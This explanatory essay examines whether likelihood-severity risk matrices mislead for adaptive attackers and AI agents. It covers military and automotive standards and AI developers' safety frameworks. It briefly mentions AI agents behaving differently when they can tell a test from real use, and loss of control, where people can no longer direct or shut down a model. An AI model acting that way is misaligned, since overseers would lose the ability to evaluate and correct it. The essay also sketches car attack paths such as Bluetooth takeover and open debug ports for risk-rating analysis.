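# Do likelihood-severity matrices mislead when the threat is an adaptive adversary or an AI agent?

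## What a likelihood-severity matrix is

A likelihood-severity matrix, or risk matrix, is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. To rate a possible harm, a person picks one category for how likely it is and another for how bad it would be, then reads the risk level in the cell where the two meet. Engineers use these grids for weapons, ships and oil platforms. The UK government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), plots floods and terrorist attacks on the same matrix. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the method to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. But the method was developed around accidents, and it is much less clear whether it works when the danger is a person planning an attack or an AI system that acts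 on its own.

### Rating a slippery floor

The grid below comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It omits the standard's bottom row, which is for hazards that designers have eliminated.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
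| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

For example, a rater might assess the risk of someone slipping on an office building's stone entrance floor when it rains. The standard describes a Probable event as one that will occur several times in the life of the item, and an Occasional event as one that is likely to occur at some time. People have slipped here in most winters, so the rater picks Probable. For severity, Marginal covers an injury that costs at least one day's work, Critical covers a permanent partial disability, and Catastrophic covers a death. A slip usually results in a sprained wrist and a few days at home, so the rater picks Marginal. The matrix rates a risk that is Probable and Marginal as Serious.

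Most organisations colour the cells. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) describes the common scheme, which runs from green for the lowest risks through yellow and orange to red for the highest. A Serious risk would be orange, which calls for action. In a US military programme, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The standard also ranks the remedies, with designing out the hazard first and warning signs and training last. If the owner of the building has the stone roughened and slips become Remote, the risk falls to Medium, which is yellow, and the owner may decide to accept it.

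The rater had to choose which outcome of a slip to rate, since some people who slip break a hip and a few die. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists as a known difficulty that when one event can end in several ways, it is hard to know which pair of likelihood and severity to enter. Here the choice matters little if a disabling fall is Occasional and a fatal fall is Remote, because the levels run diagonally across the grid and both come out as Serious. But a rater who thought a fatal fall Improbable, and entered only that, would have got Medium.

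Under the same guidance, engineers use the grid early in a project to sort problems roughly and decide which to study first. Later, it determines how senior a manager must be to review and accept each risk, and it gives non-specialists a picture they can understand quickly. The Ministry considers the grid good for comparing problems within one system but poor at measuring absolute risk, and warns against using it as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

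### Where the grid came from

The first US military standards for system safety had no matrix. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation by McAllister and Turner, an Air Force official and an engineer from the arms maker Raytheon, traces the standard's development. The original MIL-STD-882 of 1969 had only hazard levels. The 1977 edition added probability levels described in words, the 1984 edition combined the two in a matrix in an appendix, and the 1993 edition added numerical boundaries and levels for accepting risk.

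Numerical scoring of hazards predates the grid. The 1977 edition of the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* had no grid, but it gave an example of risk assessment in which analysts could assign numbers to the severity and probability categories, combine them mathematically and rank the hazards by the result. It did not specify which numbers to use or how to combine them.

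According to McAllister and Turner, a committee chose the boundaries without basing them on measurements. It had too few levels to go down in steps of ten, so the scale jumps from one in a thousand to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it had seemed unapproachably small. Moseman (2024), in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, searched the historical literature of mathematics, risk and engineering for the method's origins and found neither testing nor a mathematical foundation. This history does not show whether the matrix ranks risks well, since a rule of thumb can do so tolerably without a theory behind it.

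The grid spread from military procurement to many other fields. The UK Ministry of Defence reproduces versions from shipping, offshore oil and gas, and IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment techniques for any industry. The versions differ in the number of bands, the names of the levels and which corner holds the worst risks.

### What the labels measure

Most definitions of risk mention likelihood and severity, the two axes of the matrix. The EU's AI Act, as cited in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition leaves open how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected loss. If the chance of a fall in the entrance hall is 10% a year, and a fall costs £5,000,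 the expected loss is £500 a year.

A bill that is certain to be £500 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £500,000 bill have the same expected loss, but the second could ruin a small firm. Wall argues for this reason that a risk assessment needs the decision-maker's own valuation of each outcome as well as the outcomes and their probabilities. He simulates twenty years of earthquake damage and presents the resulting spread of costs to a decision-maker who weighs losses more heavily than gains. The risk is significant if this person counts any cost above 20 units as a loss, but not if the threshold is above about 27.8 units. Wall is right that expected loss doesn't capture everything about a risk, but it is still the simplest measure for checking whether a matrix ranks larger risks above smaller ones.

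A matrix does not contain the quantities needed for that multiplication. Its categories form an ordinal scale, a type that Stevens (1946) distinguished from others in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. *On the use of ordinal scoring scales in social life cycle assessment* (Arvidsson, 2018) explains that the order of the values on such a scale is known but the distance between them is not. Writing 1 to 5 in place of "never" to "always" makes the distances look known, but they are not. Pounds, metres and probabilities are on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called twice another.

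Many users of matrices still multiply the two labels, and Wall finds this to be the most common way of scoring a cell. Suppose hazard A has likelihood 3 and severity 2, and hazard B has likelihood 1 and severity 4. The products are 6 and 4, so A ranks higher. But the severity labels 1, 2, 3, 4 only indicate order, so 1, 2, 5, 10 would be equally valid. With those labels A still scores 6 but B scores 10, so B ranks higher even though neither hazard has changed. Stevens's rule, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes it, is to use only statistics that remain valid under every equally legitimate way of assigning the numbers. Expected loss meets this rule, because changing from pounds to pence multiplies every result by 100 and keeps the ranking the same. The product of two ordinal labels does not meet it, and in that sense has no fixed meaning.

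A US Army matrix that Wall reproduces shows how loosely people treat such numbers. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, and weights them 0.4 and 0.6, with no stated reason for the scales or the weights. Wall writes the formula as a weighted product, but the scores in the cells are weighted sums. The worst cell, for example, holds 4.4, which is 0.4 × 5 plus 0.6 × 4.

### How wide a category is

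Some matrices tie their categories to quantities, so the spacing of the boundaries matters. Linear categories have equal widths, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. They suit frequent events but are nearly useless for rare ones, because a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance both fall in the lowest category. Logarithmic categories have boundaries that grow by a constant multiple. The UK's national register has boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before. The US standard's boundaries for financial damage are $100,000, $1 million and $10 million.

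Adding the labels is a sound way to combine them when the categories are logarithmic. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each step on both scales stands for a factor of ten, the sum of the two labels tracks expected loss. The shipping matrix that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces adds its labels in this way. An accident with frequency 7 and severity 1 scores 8, and so does one with frequency 5 and severity 3. With tenfold steps, the first is a hundred times as frequent and a hundredth as severe, so the two have the same expected loss and should score the same, whereas multiplying the labels would give 7 and 15.

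Even a well-built logarithmic grid is coarse. If a likelihood band runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 a year, and a severity band from one death to ten, the expected number of deaths in that cell varies by a factor of 100. The jump in the US scale makes the range wider still. In the 2000 edition, Remote ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. For damage of between $1 million and $10 million, the expected loss in that band ranges from $1 to $10,000. Such cells give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which is called range compression. They also allow rank reversal, in which a smaller risk is rated above a larger one.

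A likelihood also needs a unit of exposure: per trip, per vehicle, per year, per fleet. MIL-STD-882E therefore describes each level twice. A Remote mishap is "unlikely, but possible" in the life of one item, but across a whole fleet it "can reasonably be expected to occur". The link between the two columns is a short formula. If an event has probability p on each try, the chance that it fails to happen on one try is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails to happen on all of n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

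1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 9.6% in ten tries, 63% in a hundred and 99.3% in five hundred. These figures assume that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of success on the next. That assumption is reasonable for a thousand identical valves in separate buildings, but poor for someone who learns from each failed attempt.

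### Faults, attackers and AI agents

A frayed brake cable is a random fault. Better maintenance lowers the chance of a break, and the chance stays lower until something physical changes. The fault does not depend on what an engineer has written in a risk assessment. The American standard addresses events like this, since it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage.

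An adaptive adversary is an attacker who chooses what to do after learning something about the defence. For example, a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try the kitchen window. The householder had correctly rated entry by the window as Remote while the door was the easier way in, but that rating became wrong once the householder acted on the assessment and fitted the lock.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running programs or sending messages. The agent may itself cause the harm, unlike when a criminal uses AI as a tool. Koessler and Schuett likewise distinguish malicious people who misuse AI from AI systems that do not do what their developers or operators want. How often an agent misbehaves may depend on its instructions, the tools it can use, and whether it can tell a test from real use, so a likelihood estimated in one setting may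 not hold in another.

The car industry rates accidents and attacks under separate standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434, but British civil planners put both on one grid. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that assessors of an attack weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into a single percentage that can be compared with the likelihood of a flood. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 register gives a cyber-attack on a water company a likelihood of 5–25%, the same band as a new pandemic.

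Assessors look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks because, according to the UK government, malicious threats can change much more quickly. This makes ratings on the shared grid less comparable. An attack with a 15% chance over two years falls in the 5–25% band. If the rate stayed constant, the formula for repeated tries would put its chance over five years at about 33%, one band higher. The shorter window limits how outdated an attack's rating can become, but it does not account for attackers who change their plans in response to the defences that the rating prompted.

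Replacing the matrix's categories with numbers would fix some of its problems. A householder who replaces "Remote" with "0.4% a year" recovers information the broad category lost, and can multiply the figure by a loss in pounds. But if a burglar responds to a new lock on the door by trying the window, 0.4% is as wrong as "Remote" was. Which of the matrix's problems come from its coarseness, and which come from treating attackers and AI agents as if they were random failures?

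## How the car industry's standards rate accidents and attacks

A car's headlamps can go out at night because a chip has failed or because someone has broken into the car's computers and switched the lamps off. Either could cause the same crash, but carmakers rate the failed chip under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and the break-in under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity. To rate a malfunction, engineers estimate how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, and to rate an attack, they estimate how easy it would be to carry out. Neither standard has them estimate the likelihood of the harm itself, as they would for an ordinary matrix.

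### Grading a malfunction

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* describes the procedure for rating malfunctions. At the concept stage, before the detailed design exists, engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure runs from E1, for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for situations that arise on almost every drive. Controllability runs from C1, where nearly everyone could avoid the harm, to C3, where more than one person in ten could not. Each scale also has a zero rank, and a hazard rated zero on any of them needs no special grade.

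The standard combines the ratings in a table, which gives the same results as adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. The ASIL determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop the part. With a sum of 6 or less, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. For the worst injuries, S3, the grades are:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
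|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

Exposure covers only the driving situation, not the chance that the part fails. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US road-safety agency, contrasts this with the American military standard, in which raters estimate the probability of the mishap. A steering controller that fails once a week and one that fails once in a century get the same ASIL if the situations, the injuries and the driver's chances of avoiding them are the same. The ASIL reflects how much harm to expect if the part fails, and a higher grade requires the manufacturer to do more to prevent the failure. This suits new electronics, which have no failure record, and software, which does not wear out at random as a brake cable does.

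Van Eikema Hommes analyzes a hazard with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. If the driver leaves it on while taking a curved exit ramp, the system may not slow the car safely on a tight bend because of the front radar's limits, and the car may hit the vehicle ahead. The ratings from the standard's example tables are S3 for severity, E2 for exposure, and C0 or C1 for controllability, where the loss of a driver-assistance system is classed as controllable. With C1 the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so a crash that could kill someone needs no ASIL. If drivers met such ramps often enough for E3, the sum would be 7 and the hazard would be ASIL A.

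Van Eikema Hommes objects that the evidence for the controllability rating is unclear. In aviation, accidents have occurred when pilots shared control with automation and misunderstood what it was doing. Whether drivers take over in time depends on their warnings and displays, which usually do not exist yet when engineers assign the ASIL. She argues that without valid statistics, the conservative choice is to rate by severity alone, which amounts to assuming that the dangerous situation is always present. Rarity would then no longer lower the grade, but every potentially fatal malfunction would get the same grade, no matter how easily the driver could avoid the crash. As a milder safeguard, the standard gives each hazard the grade of its worst driving situation. The cruise-control hazard could therefore receive an ASIL once engineers have examined other roads and speeds.

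### Two ways to count exposure

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises the exposure scale because engineers can either count how often a situation occurs or estimate what share of the operating time it takes up. Krisper accepts that both are reasonable, but switching between them can change the rank entirely.

For example, a driver might reverse out of a parking space on almost every trip, for ten seconds of a twenty-minute drive. Reversing is then E4 by frequency but E2 by duration, because it takes up less than 1% of the driving time. For a malfunction rated S3 and C3, frequency gives ASIL D and duration gives ASIL B. The better measure often depends on the kind of fault. If a fault strikes at a random moment, the share of time matters, because the fault is dangerous only if the car is reversing just then. If the fault lies hidden until the driver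 selects reverse, the number of times the driver reverses matters. But early in a project, the engineers may not know which kind of fault they are dealing with.

The ranks are also vaguely worded. E2 covers situations that occur a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and E3 covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. Krisper asks whether the great majority means 51% of drivers or 99%, and where the line falls between a few times a year and once a month. A situation that arises six times a year could be ranked E2 or E3. He estimates that dropping from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, so a team short of money has a reason to argue for the lower rank.

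Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. If they are, adding the ranks is valid, as it is in the shipping matrix. The description roughly fits exposure by duration, where the boundaries are at 1% and 10% of driving time. It is harder to defend for severity, because the injury descriptions don't imply that S3 is ten times as bad as S2.

Better data and sharper boundaries would reduce all of these problems, because a measurement of exposure stays valid until roads or driving habits change.

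### From a damaged headlamp to a risk value

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets out the procedure for rating attacks, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Carmakers have a legal reason to carry one out, because UN Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved.

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's worked example about headlamps. The analysts start with an asset, here the message that tells the lamp to switch on or off. They then describe a damage scenario, in which the lamp goes out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a tree. The threat scenario is that someone forges the message. Finally, they list attack paths, which are sequences of steps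 an attacker could take to do this. In one path, the attacker takes over the navigation computer through Bluetooth and uses it to send false commands. The gateway, a computer that controls traffic between the car's internal networks, forwards them to the lamp's switch.

The analysts rate the damage scenario for its safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They derive the safety rating from the severity classes of ISO 26262, so a crash that may be fatal counts as severe. They then rate the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high, and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix is:

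| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard's example the Bluetooth path has medium feasibility and the crash has severe impact, so the risk value is 4.

This matrix has no exposure rating. Engineers would lower the grade for a failed chip if drivers spent little time on dark roads. An attacker can wait until dark, so analysts set the damage scenario at night and don't lower the grade. To that extent, the method already allows for an opponent who makes choices. The matrix also leaves out controllability, the driver's ability to avoid the harm, although some methods add it back. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that EVITA, a research project on the security of in-vehicle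 networks, includes a rating for it.

### Scoring the effort

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, in which analysts give points for five things an attack demands and add them up. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
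| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

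Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, rate a headlamp attack that comes in over the car's cellular connection instead of Bluetooth. They worked from a draft of the standard and warn that their ratings are only samples. With the points of the 2021 edition, the attack scores as follows:

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
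| Take over the navigation computer | 14 days: 4 | expert: 6 | public: 0 | unlimited: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Send false commands from it | 7 days: 1 | expert: 6 | restricted: 3 | unlimited: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Get them through the gateway | 1 day: 0 | proficient: 3 | restricted: 3 | unlimited: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Whole path | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker has to complete every step, so the whole path is rated at the most demanding level in each column. Strictly, the times should be added, but 22 days is still within a month and scores the same 4 points. The points total 13, which is high feasibility. Dantas and colleagues rate the safety impact as major, so the matrix gives a risk value of 4. With the severe rating in the published standard, it would be 5.

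The path is at the top of the high band. If the analysts called the window of opportunity easy instead of unlimited, the total would be 14, the feasibility medium and the risk value 3. Time has a larger effect. If taking over the navigation computer needed five weeks instead of two, time would score 17 and the total would be 26, which would lower the feasibility from high to very low and the risk value from 4 to 1. EVITA's scale gives five weeks 10 points, which would make the total 19, the equivalent of medium. The standard's example values are therefore partly a matter of choice, and that choice can determine whether a carmaker does anything about an attack.

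### Distance as a shortcut

The attack-vector method rates feasibility only by how remote the attacker can be. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium from an adjacent position, low if the attack needs local access, and very low if it needs physical contact. The cellular attack on the headlamp comes over a network, so it rates high, while the Bluetooth attack rates medium because Bluetooth's short range counts as adjacent.

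The remaining example method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for scoring software flaws. Analysts multiply 8.22 by four numbers, which represent the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether it needs a user to act. Breier and Hou show that physical attacks always get the lowest rating under this method too. The number for a physical vector is 0.20, and the other three multiply to 0.556 at most, so the score cannot exceed 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 is rated very low.

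An attacker may buy a car part second-hand and take it apart at home, so the need for physical contact is not always the obstacle it would be for a stranger tampering with a parked car. Breier and Hou describe a 2016 attack in which researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys from a car computer they owned. After that, intercepting a single radio signal was enough to copy a driver's remote key, so victims' cars could be attacked from a distance.

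Breier and Hou also analyse an invented but realistic gateway. It has an open debug port, a connection that engineers use during development, which gives access to a secret shared by every car of that type. The attack-vector method gives this a risk value of 1, while the attack-potential method gives it a total of 3 points and a risk value of 4. In Breier and Hou's experience, many organisations act only on values of 3 or more, so those using the attack-vector method would have left the port open. Breier and Hou also examined ten published attacks on car components. All ten needed physical access for the hardware step, and the two simpler methods would rate them all very low. Because the ten were chosen from attacks that had succeeded, they can't be used to estimate how often physical attacks work, but they show that a very low rating can be badly wrong.

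The attack-potential method avoids this error, but the rating then depends on which attacker the analysts have in mind. Breier and Hou score an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's check of its software. For the first person to develop it, who needs months, the attack scores 27 points, which is very low feasibility. For someone who follows the published procedure, it scores 11 (high) on their own car, 15 (medium) with a workshop's access, and 21 (low) if they have to reach a victim's car unnoticed. These scores reflect real differences in the work required, but the threat gets only one rating. Breier and Hou propose rating it for someone who copies a known attack and has the widest access among those who could cause the damage.

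### Effort without motive

ISO/SAE define attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions in an attack path. All five factors of the attack-potential method fit this definition because they describe what an attack requires, and none of them covers whether anyone wants to carry it out.

Suppose two attacks each need an expert, two weeks, restricted knowledge and a laptop. One lets a thief drive the car away, and the other switches off a stranger's headlamps for no gain. Both score 13, so both are rated highly feasible. The impact rating leaves out motive too, because it measures harm to road users, not benefit to the attacker. If the headlamp attack could cause a fatal crash, it would rank above the theft, even if thieves tried the theft every night and nobody ever tried the headlamp attack.

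Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that EVITA's categories of motive include money, a reputation as a hacker, faster journeys, a competitor's secrets and mass terrorism. Analysts use these motives to work out which attacks to look for, but leave them out of the feasibility score. Assessors for the British risk register, by contrast, count intent towards the likelihood.

There are good reasons to leave motive out. A car may be in service for well over a decade, and nobody knows who will want to attack it in its tenth year. But engineers can test how long it takes to break into the car's computers, and they can make it take longer. Effort also affects the frequency of attacks somewhat, because more people can carry out an easy attack. Feasibility is a useful measure of how well a design resists attack.

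The feasibility rating misleads when people read it as a forecast. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe feasibility as a matter of effort but then call the value that goes into the risk matrix the likelihood of the attack path, and so do Dantas and colleagues. Someone who reads "high" as "probable" will overestimate the likelihood of easy attacks that benefit nobody. Underestimating the likelihood of difficult attacks is more dangerous. An attack that needs several experts and half a year rates very low, but a criminal group that expects a large payoff or a well-resourced terrorist organisation may still attempt it.

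### Choosing the easiest path

Many threats have more than one attack path. Under the standard's example rule, such a threat takes the rating of its easiest path. If the cellular path to the headlamp is rated high and the Bluetooth path is rated medium, the threat is rated high.

This rule partly accounts for an attacker's freedom to choose among paths. If the carmaker secures the cellular connection, the feasibility of the threat falls only to medium, because the attacker can still use Bluetooth. An analyst who had rated the cellular path alone would have reported a much larger improvement. The rule also helps analysts decide what to fix first. Breier and Hou point out that it is a mistake to pay for laboratory tests of whether a key leaks through a chip's power consumption while anyone can read the same key through an open debug port. The carmaker should close the port first, and the analysts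 should then reassess which path is easiest.

However, the rule gives ten equally easy paths the same rating as one. If each path had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried all ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding, against 10% for an attacker with only one path. The rating also doesn't improve if the carmaker closes nine of the ten paths. That is fair if attackers can easily find the remaining path, but too harsh if finding a way in is most of the difficulty. Analysts can count the paths in an attack tree, but the rule discards that number because it keeps only the maximum.

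The rule also works only within a single threat scenario. An attacker who can no longer reach the headlamps may turn to the door locks. Analysts rate the locks separately, and that rating stays the same because the locks have become no easier to break. More people may now try to break them, but feasibility does not measure the number of attempts.

### What the standards leave to the user

ISO 26262 fixes the table that turns the three ratings into an ASIL. ISO/SAE 21434 requires four impact levels, four feasibility levels and a risk value from 1 to 5, but largely lets users decide how to reach them. The standard marks each provision as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission. RC-15-11 and RC-15-12, the provisions in the title of Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, are recommendations.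 The point tables, the matrix and the easiest-path rule are examples. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023), which draws on projects and discussions with at least seven automotive companies, reports that most companies use their own adaptations.

A compliant company therefore need not share the faults of the example tables. It may replace the matrix with its own formula, such as one that multiplies estimated probabilities by estimated losses. It would still have to convert the result into a whole number from 1 to 5, which would lose some of the detail.

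A company's own formula can also be worse than the standard's example. Marques and colleagues built one from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. They score the likelihood of an attack and the skill it requires, each as 1, 3 or 5, and add the two scores to get feasibility. As they describe it, the formula wrongly rates an attack as more feasible when it requires more skill. Their method gave the forged headlamp command a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They attribute the difference to their feasibility calculation and suggest that 3 may be more realistic. But they also took the severity from the catalogue, which describes the effect on a typical computer system rather than a crash at night. With the catalogue's top severity, their matrix would have given 4.

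A low rating can also reduce how much checking follows. The standard has an optional counterpart to the ASIL called the cybersecurity assurance level, which sets how rigorous the security work should be on a scale from 1 to 4. In the standard's example, the level depends on the impact and the attack vector. Breier and Hou note that physical attacks get level 1 for moderate or major impact and level 2 for severe impact, the lowest level for each impact rating. A company that follows the example will therefore do the least to test the assumption that physical attacks are hard.

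After a car goes on sale, the ISO/SAE standard requires companies to keep collecting security information for ongoing risk assessments, and to manage vulnerabilities until support for the car ends. UN Regulation 155 also requires a process for keeping the risk assessment current. But Grimm and colleagues find the ISO/SAE standard unclear about how to update a TARA. It mentions only in a side note that analysts can revise threat scenarios when they evaluate a security event, and it does not explain when they should revise the feasibility ratings.

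## How AI developers and regulators rate risk

Koessler and Schuett recommended the likelihood-severity matrix to AI companies in 2023. The large developers have since published safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Rather than use the matrix, most of these frameworks sort models by what they can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards at each level. Some frameworks mention likelihood, but it usually doesn't determine whether a company may release a model.

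### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these duties, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (Measure 3.4). They may express the estimate in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format.

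One company could therefore rate an AI-assisted attack on a power grid as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Another could give it a probability of 1–5% a year and a cost of €1–10 billion, for an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million a year. Both formats match examples in the Code, but only the numerical estimate can be compared with estimates for other risks or checked against later events. Measure 3.4 also doesn't require a time period, so a signatory could write "1–5%" without stating whether it means per year or over the life of the model.

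Measure 4.1 covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or the estimated size of the risk. They may use a different kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one that the Code specifies. Signatories must take their risk analysis into account when they decide, including the estimate from Measure 3.4, and must justify why their tiers keep the risk acceptable. However, the criteria for acceptability need not include a probability.

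Signatories must also leave a safety margin. For example, a developer that considers a model dangerous once it can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks might act at 60%. The margin must allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. Including the last group partly accounts for attackers who respond to defences, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

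### Capability tiers at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber-attacks; from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company is still working out how to assess harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

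Where practicable, OpenAI expresses these estimates as capability tiers, which contain no probabilities. In the lowest tier for cyber-attacks, a model offers about as much help as public sources, or assists with known attack methods. In the middle tier, it removes obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In the top tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

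A set of tiers like this resembles a single column of a risk matrix. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion fixes the severity, and the rows are levels of capability instead of likelihood. Capability and severity are not fully separate, because the higher tiers often involve worse harms as well as more capable models.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. These could be the labels in the cells of a matrix, but Microsoft assigns them according to capability. It uses likelihood earlier in the process, when it screens newly identified risks and chooses which scenarios to test. Its definitions for weapons nevertheless fit into a small grid:

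| Person the model helps | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with PhD-level training | Medium | High | Critical |
| Person with a general science education | High | – | – |
| Low-skilled person | Critical | – | – |

Microsoft does not define the empty cells. The amount of help also varies, from "some assistance" at the medium level to a "meaningful uplift" at the high level. The columns roughly represent severity. The rows represent how many people could carry out an attack with the model's help, since far more people lack scientific training than have a doctorate. The rows are close to the car industry's attack feasibility rating, which also leaves out how many people want to attack.

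Microsoft can release a model under its ordinary AI programme if the model is rated low or medium risk. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards, after which Microsoft rates the model again. If the rating is still high or critical, Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment. It has not yet set risk levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

A capability rating is only as reliable as the tests behind it. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. Microsoft tries to match the effort a real attacker could put in, for example by giving the model extra training or useful software before a test. It also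 repeats its initial screening at least every six months.

### NVIDIA's two scores

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, still multiplies likelihood by severity, but only in the more detailed of its two assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the preliminary assessment, the company rates a product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes its model-risk score, from 1 to 5. Any frontier model scores 5 because it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities, so the score can't show which of two frontier models is more dangerous. An independent committee must then approve the model's detailed assessment. Ordinary safeguards do not lower the score, although using technical controls to restrict the model to a narrow use can.

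In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors can be 0.5, 1 or 2. Severity is the sum of the scores for duration and speed of onset. A hazard that has high frequency (4), is permanent (2), develops rapidly (1), is hard to detect (1) and strikes at random (2) scores 4 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 36.

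The formula has no term for the number of people harmed or the money lost. A sudden, permanent harm gets the maximum severity whether it affects one person or a million. A hazard with high probability counts for only four times as much as one with very low probability, though it could be thousands of times more likely. Simkin and colleagues consider the exact score less informative than comparisons between models and types of risk. But those comparisons are also less informative if the formula ignores how many people are harmed.

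Their sample entry rates a disinformation hazard at 49 and cuts this to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output. No combination of the permitted values gives 49, because the highest possible score below 64 is 48, though this error may have no practical effect since the entry is only a template. The apparent tenfold reduction in risk does not come from any measurement, despite the precise-looking scores.

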